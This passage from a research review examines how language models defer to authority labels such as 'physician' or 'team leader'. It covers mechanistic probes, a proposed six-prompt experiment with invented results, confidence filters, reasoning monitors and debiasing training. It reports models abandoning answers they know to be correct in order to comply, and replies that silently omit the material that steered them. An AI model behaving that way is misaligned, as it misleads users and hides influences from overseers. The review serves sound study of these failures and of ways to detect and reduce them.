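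Adding or subtracting a vector can also push activations to values that never occur naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, avoided this by swapping values between real prompts. They first found an authority direction from prompts where the claim was true, so that the model had no conflict to resolve. They then took pairs of prompts with false claims, such as one that said the grass is "definitely purple" and one that called the same claim an unverified rumour, and swapped their values along that direction in eight layers.

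They report that the swaps closed 68% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while random swaps had almost no effect. These figures sum the effects of swaps in both directions, so the average swap closed about half as much, or 15% to 34%. The models use this signal when they choose between a claim and their own knowledge, but most of the effect of authority works through some other mechanism.

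The signal also depends on the task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction from the colour questions closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for a direction from the material questions. With facts about states and countries, a direction from one topic identified high-authority prompts on the other almost perfectly, but swapping values along it at any single layer hardly changed the answers. Researchers can therefore sometimes read a signal from a model's activations that the model does not use.

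### Where the endorsed answer takes over

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* traces how the answer changes from layer to layer. Joswin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B medical questions in which a physician endorsed a wrong option. They applied each model's final output step to the activations at every layer, a method called the logit lens, to see which option was ahead there. The endorsed option took a lasting lead at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. Joswin and colleagues call these layers late, though layer 17 is only about halfway through Llama's 32.

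Joswin and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to identify the correct option from the model's activations on prompts without an endorsement. On questions where the physician's endorsement changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after the endorsed option became dominant, compared with 25% for guessing. They conclude that the endorsement erases the correct answer from the activations.

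That conclusion is too strong. Gemma had answered these questions correctly without the endorsement, so the probes would produce the same result whether they read the option Gemma is about to give or the option it represents as correct. Gemma could also still hold the correct answer in a form that the probes never learned to read. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma reasoned correctly that a patient with untreated diabetes would have low bicarbonate in the urine, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as raised. That answer looks more like compliance than updating, because Gemma still had the relevant knowledge.

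Joswin and colleagues also measured how the physician's endorsement changed the activations for each question. Adding that change to the activations for the same question without the endorsement reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips, while adding the average change across questions reproduced at most 7%. The change for a single question probably encodes the endorsed letter, so this test shows that the activations contain the new answer but not why the model switched to it.

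A more direct test would use follow-up questions that depend on the answer. After a model switches from Canberra to Sydney, a researcher could ask where Australia's parliament meets. If the model answers Canberra, it has probably just repeated the endorsed option. If it answers Sydney, the endorsement has changed more than one reply, although the model may only be staying consistent with its earlier answer.

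## How to use confidence as a secondary check

An experiment with six prompts per question can track a model's confidence in one option and separate the effect of an authority label from the effect of the claim itself.

### Six prompts for each question

Take the Australian question again, with a model that first answers C, Canberra.

| Prompt | Line added | Endorsed option |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | (none) | None |
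| Repeat question | Please answer the question again. | None |
| Unlabelled wrong claim | Jack thinks the answer is A. | Sydney |
| Labelled wrong claim | Jack (team leader) thinks the answer is A. | Sydney |
| Unlabelled correct claim | Jack thinks the answer is C. | Canberra |
| Labelled correct claim | Jack (team leader) thinks the answer is C. | Canberra |

The experimenter picks the wrong option in advance and uses it in both wrong claims.

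The repeat question measures how many answers change for no reason. It has to show the first answer if the other follow-up prompts do, and hide it if they don't. The averages in Kumaran and colleagues' 2025 test imply that blank advice changed about 12% of Gemma 3 12B's answers when the first answer was hidden. Blank advice changed none when the first answer was visible.

Correct claims are most informative on questions that the model first got wrong. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, a benchmark that includes such cases. Each of its 1,000 questions appears in four versions: alone, with context pointing to a wrong answer, with similar context pointing to the right answer, and with irrelevant context. The context might be an answer key, a search result or a lecture note. Misleading context turned 10.5% of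 GPT-5.5's correct answers into wrong ones, and 51.7% of the correct answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% of the MIST questions correctly without help, so correct context could improve its answers on only about 40 questions. Testing useful deference requires harder questions. MIST also never presents the same claim without its source, so it measures the effect of the whole context rather than the effect of the label alone.

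### What to record

For each prompt, the experimenter records the chosen answer, the probability of every option letter, and the model's stated confidence in both its first answer and the endorsed option. The request has to name the option, as in "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the answer is Sydney?", so that the model rates Sydney even if it has kept Canberra. Asking about each option in a separate copy of the conversation prevents one rating from influencing the other.

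The label's effect on confidence is the average difference between two ratings of the same option:

(1/n) Σ_i [c_i(x_i, labelled) − c_i(x_i, unlabelled)]

Here x_i is the endorsed option for question i, and c_i is the model's confidence in it. The same formula works for probabilities and for stated confidence. The average should cover all questions the model first got right, or all those it first got wrong, and not just the ones where its answer flipped, because a label can change which questions flip.

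The experimenter also needs to check that the ratings can move, since a ceiling or the wording of the request can hide a change.

### An invented set of results

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly at first. The table gives invented results for those 600 questions when Jack endorses a wrong option. All figures are percentages or ratings out of 100.

| Prompt | Chose endorsed option | Probability of first answer | Probability of endorsed option | Stated confidence in first answer | Stated confidence in endorsed option |
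|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0 | 75 | 10 | 80 | 15 |
| Repeat question | 2 | 74 | 11 | 79 | 15 |
| Unlabelled claim | 15 | 64 | 22 | 71 | 26 |
| Labelled claim | 35 | 48 | 39 | 69 | 28 |

Suppose also that the model's average confidence rating for the answer it chose is 76 with either claim. A researcher who used only that rating to measure confidence would report that the label changed many of the model's answers but did not change its confidence.

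The label added 20 percentage points to the flip rate and 17 to the endorsed option's probability, but only 2 points to the model's separate confidence rating for that option. The rating was not fixed, because the unlabelled claim had already raised it by 11 points. These results would be some evidence that the label changed the model's output more than its assessment of the options. They would not prove compliance, because a model's stated confidence and its letter probabilities come partly from different computations. If stated confidence in the endorsed option had also risen by 17 points, from 26 to 43, the results would fit evidential updating better.

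Suppose Jack endorses the correct option on the 400 questions that the model first got wrong. The model corrects 8% of them when it answers again without seeing a claim, 25% after the unlabelled claim and 45% after the labelled one. The label effect is again 20 points, or 80 extra corrections if Jack is always right. On the other 600 questions, the model loses 120 correct answers through the same effect if Jack is always wrong.

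A real team leader would be right some of the time. If Jack is right on a share r of both kinds of question, the label adds 80r correct answers and removes 120(1 − r). It helps overall only if r is above 60%, which is also the model's accuracy. Whenever the label effect is equally large in both directions, following the title improves accuracy only if the source is more accurate than the model.

### What each combination supports

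The next table compares a labelled claim with the same claim unlabelled. The confidence column refers to stated confidence.

| Flips | Confidence | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Rises for the endorsed option and for the chosen answer | The model rates the endorsed option as much more likely | Whether the source deserves that much weight, and whether the rating reflects correctness or readiness to commit |
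| More | Rises for the endorsed option but not for the chosen answer | Updating against a first answer that the model held firmly | Compliance, with a rating that merely follows the new answer |
| More | Does not rise for the endorsed option | Compliance or a learned shortcut | A scale that cannot register the change |
| No more | Rises for the endorsed option | An influence too weak to change these answers | Whether it would change less certain ones |
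| No more | Does not change | No detectable label effect | Whether the unlabelled claim had already moved answers as far as they could go |
| Fewer | Falls for the endorsed option | The label counts against the claim, as "patient" did in medical questions | Whether the model doubts the source's knowledge or has learned to discount the word |

Letter probabilities cannot produce the third row when the answer is the most probable letter, because a flip then requires the endorsed letter's probability to overtake all the others, whatever the reason for the flip. Only stated confidence can stay unchanged when the answer flips, so it is worth collecting even though it is noisier.

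If harmful flips are about as common after the repeat question as after the labelled claim, the model is just unstable, and none of these readings applies. A clear result in one row is stronger evidence if the experimenter also varies the source's reliability or asks follow-up questions that depend on the answer.

### Filters and weighted votes

Some systems accept an answer automatically if the model's confidence is above a threshold and send the rest for review. Suppose such a system receives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right. It accepts 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 90% of the accepted answers are right. Suppose a "senior expert" then endorses wrong answers, and the model changes 100 of the 720 right answers to wrong ones. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how the outcome depends on the model's confidence.

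| Confidence after the flips | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No endorsement, no flips | 800 | 80 | 90.0% |
| Stays level | 800 | 180 | 77.5% |
| Falls, so that 60 flipped answers miss the threshold | 740 | 120 | 83.8% |
| Rises, so that 30 flipped answers the filter used to reject now pass | 830 | 210 | 74.7% |

The filter misses all 100 new errors if confidence stays level, and catches only a few if it falls slightly. Suppose a model gives whole-number scores, none of them rises, and the average drops by half a point, about the drop Qu and colleagues found. Then at most half of the scores dropped. If each of those dropped by one point, the filter catches only answers whose scores were exactly at the threshold.

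In experiments, confidence filters have had modest results against related errors. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested whether models would try to prove false theorems at a user's request. The researchers sampled 16 responses per problem from two Qwen3 models and kept the one with the highest or the lowest stated confidence. Choosing the larger model's least confident response worked best, reducing sycophantic answers by 6.4 points. The other combinations had little effect or increased sycophantic answers.

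*To See or To Please* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and kept only the half of their answers that scored highest on proxy measures of confidence. Filtering with the best measure raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average, but lowered it by 0.7 points for Pixtral-12B, which had the largest share of sycophantic answers (71.8%). The study concludes that such filtering cannot fix sycophantic answers when the model is "internally confident".

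Weighting votes by confidence has the same weakness. If two models choose Canberra with a confidence of 0.4 each and a third follows a label to Sydney with a confidence of 0.9, Sydney wins by 0.9 to 0.8. If following the label had lowered the third model's confidence to 0.7, Canberra would have won. When all three models see the same label, they are likely to make the same errors, and weighting offers even less protection.

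A more direct check is to ask the question again without the endorsement and compare the answers. This would find nearly all the label-driven changes in the example, regardless of how confidence changed. It requires a second query and also flags useful corrections, so another method is needed to determine which answer is better supported.

### Whether the reasoning mentions the claim

A model's written reasoning may show an influence that its confidence does not. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this on 1,153 medical questions, adding either a bare assertion of a wrong answer or a made-up clinical claim that supported it. Another model judged whether the written reasoning mentioned the added material, and it agreed closely with a human annotator on a sample of 100 questions.

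The two open-weight models wrote out their full reasoning before replying, and they left the added material unmentioned in only 2% to 19% of these reasoning traces. They omitted it much more often in their replies. In the table, a "silent" reply is one that does not mention the added material. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Silent replies, bare answer | Silent replies, fabricated evidence | Silent replies that chose the wrong option, bare answer | Silent replies that chose the wrong option, fabricated evidence |
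|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (14B) | 73 | 10 | 88 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 54 | 72 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 52 | 61 | 2 |

Most silent replies had resisted the prompt's content when it was fabricated evidence, but had followed it when it was a bare answer. An overseer who doesn't know what was in the prompt therefore cannot treat silence as a good sign. When GPT-5.4 was given a bare answer, 87% of its replies were silent, so silence did little to distinguish steered replies from the rest.

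Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, read either the reasoning or the reply and estimate how likely it was that something other than clinical evidence had steered the answer. They set the threshold so that this monitor wrongly flagged 5% of answers to questions with nothing added. When the monitor read the reasoning with general instructions, it caught 46% of GPT-OSS-120B's steered answers. With a description of typical warning signs, it caught 78%, but that figure is probably optimistic because the researchers wrote the description after studying the same data. When the monitor read only the replies, it caught at most 32% of any model's steered answers.

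At these rates, many flags would be false alarms if steering were rare. If 100 of 1,000 answers were steered, a monitor reading the reasoning would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the others, so 63% of its flags would be right. A monitor reading the replies would catch 32, and 42% of its flags would be right. Steered answers can also be correct. The test included no answers that had followed a correct claim, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would flag a useful correction.

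The added material in this test had no named source, so a title such as "team leader" could be easier or harder to detect. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of reasoning that mentions authority. In one, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B correctly worked out that clocks on a fast spaceship appear to run slow, then noted that an "authoritative analysis" favoured the other option and wrote "I should trust the expert opinion here". Such a statement is much better evidence of deference than a confidence score of 7 or 8.

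A model can also mention an authority, say it rejects the authority's influence, and follow it anyway. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B to imitate examples of independent reasoning. In 50 sampled traces, the model used the language of independence in 89% but relevant subject knowledge in only 12%. On the clock question, it wrote that it should not let authority influence its judgment, then chose the endorsed option without using any physics.

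### Reducing undue deference

Wang and colleagues' main method, Epistemic Independence Training, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. They added claims about majority opinion to two-option questions and made the claims right exactly half the time, so the claims give no information about the answer and following them does not improve accuracy. The rewards below exclude a 0.1 bonus for correct formatting.

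| | Model chooses the endorsed option | Model chooses the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Claim is right | 1.0 | −0.3 |

Under these rewards, the best strategy is to go slightly against the claim, whereas Wang and colleagues say it is to ignore the claim. If the endorsed option is right with probability r, choosing it gives an average reward of 1.5r − 0.5, and choosing the other option gives 1.5 − 1.8r. The endorsed option has the higher average reward only when r is above about 61%, so a model that is evenly split should pick the other one.

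The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, in percent, on 432 questions from subjects that were not in its training.

| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 77.0 | 84.4 |
| Majority endorses the wrong option | 70.1 | 83.3 |
| Authority endorses the wrong option | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Authority endorses the correct option | 82.5 | 87.9 |

Training reduced the accuracy lost to majority claims from 6.9 points to 1.1, but the benefit carried over poorly to authority claims. The share of answers that stayed the same after a wrong authority claim rose from 68.5% to 72.9%, but that measure also counts wrong answers that stay wrong. Compared with no claim, a wrong authority claim lowered accuracy by 3.9 points before training and 8.8 after it. For Llama-3.2-3B, training reduced this loss from about 41 points to 26.

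In a separate test of correct authority claims, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 84.67% before training to 89.33% after it, while its accuracy with no claim barely changed (77.33% before, 76.67% after). Wang and colleagues conclude that the trained model accepts legitimate authority more readily. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, in which case the rise is only seven answers. In the larger test above, a correct authority claim added 5.5 points before training but 3.5 after it. The results are reasonable evidence that the training did not destroy useful deference, but weak evidence that it increased it.

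The balance between correct and wrong claims in the training data matters. When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on wrong majority claims, it kept its answer after a wrong claim 84.2% of the time, up from 63.6%. But it also learned to oppose the majority, so the rate after a correct claim fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

Sun and colleagues found the same danger with a different method. They trained models to prefer a correct response to one that had followed misleading context. Their balanced version, SCOPE, presents each pair of responses with no context and with misleading, correct and irrelevant context. The table compares SCOPE with training on misleading context alone and with a simple warning in the prompt.

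| Model and method | Correct answers lost to misleading context (%) | Accuracy with no context (%) | Accuracy with correct context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 35.0 | 94.5 | 98.1 |
| Warning | 18.3 | 92.8 | 96.5 |
| Misleading context only | 19.1 | 91.7 | 95.4 |
| SCOPE | 16.3 | 95.0 | 98.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unchanged | 31.5 | 69.5 | 78.5 |
| Warning | 21.6 | 69.0 | 77.2 |
| Misleading context only | 23.3 | 70.9 | 56.4 |
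| SCOPE | 20.6 | 72.0 | 80.0 |

After training on misleading context alone, Llama scored 14.5 points lower with correct context than with none. A researcher who tested only wrong claims would have concluded that the training improved the model. SCOPE avoided this drop, but a warning reduced harmful flips almost as much as SCOPE did and lowered accuracy with correct context by only 1 or 2 points.

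The correct and misleading contexts in MIST have similar sources and styles, so a model cannot tell them apart by their labels. It has to check the suggested answer against what it can work out itself. SCOPE could therefore make a model better at checking answers without making it better at judging which sources to trust.

Shapira and colleagues tested simpler methods, using system prompts that warned only about agreeing with the user and, in open-weight models, also adjusting internal activations. These methods made models less likely to adopt users' answers, but also less likely to adopt answers from reliable sources, even though half of the sources' answers were correct. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 in the four frontier models and 0.90 in the two open-weight ones. Differences in how firmly models hold their first answers cannot explain this correlation, because the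 comparison is within each model. Chain-of-thought and reflection prompts had a similar drawback in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

SCOPE's results suggest that including correct claims as well as wrong ones in training may avoid the trade-off, but they come from two small models. All of these comparisons measure answers, so they don't show whether a trained model that still follows a wrong label would report lower confidence. A filter would need that lower confidence to catch the remaining errors.
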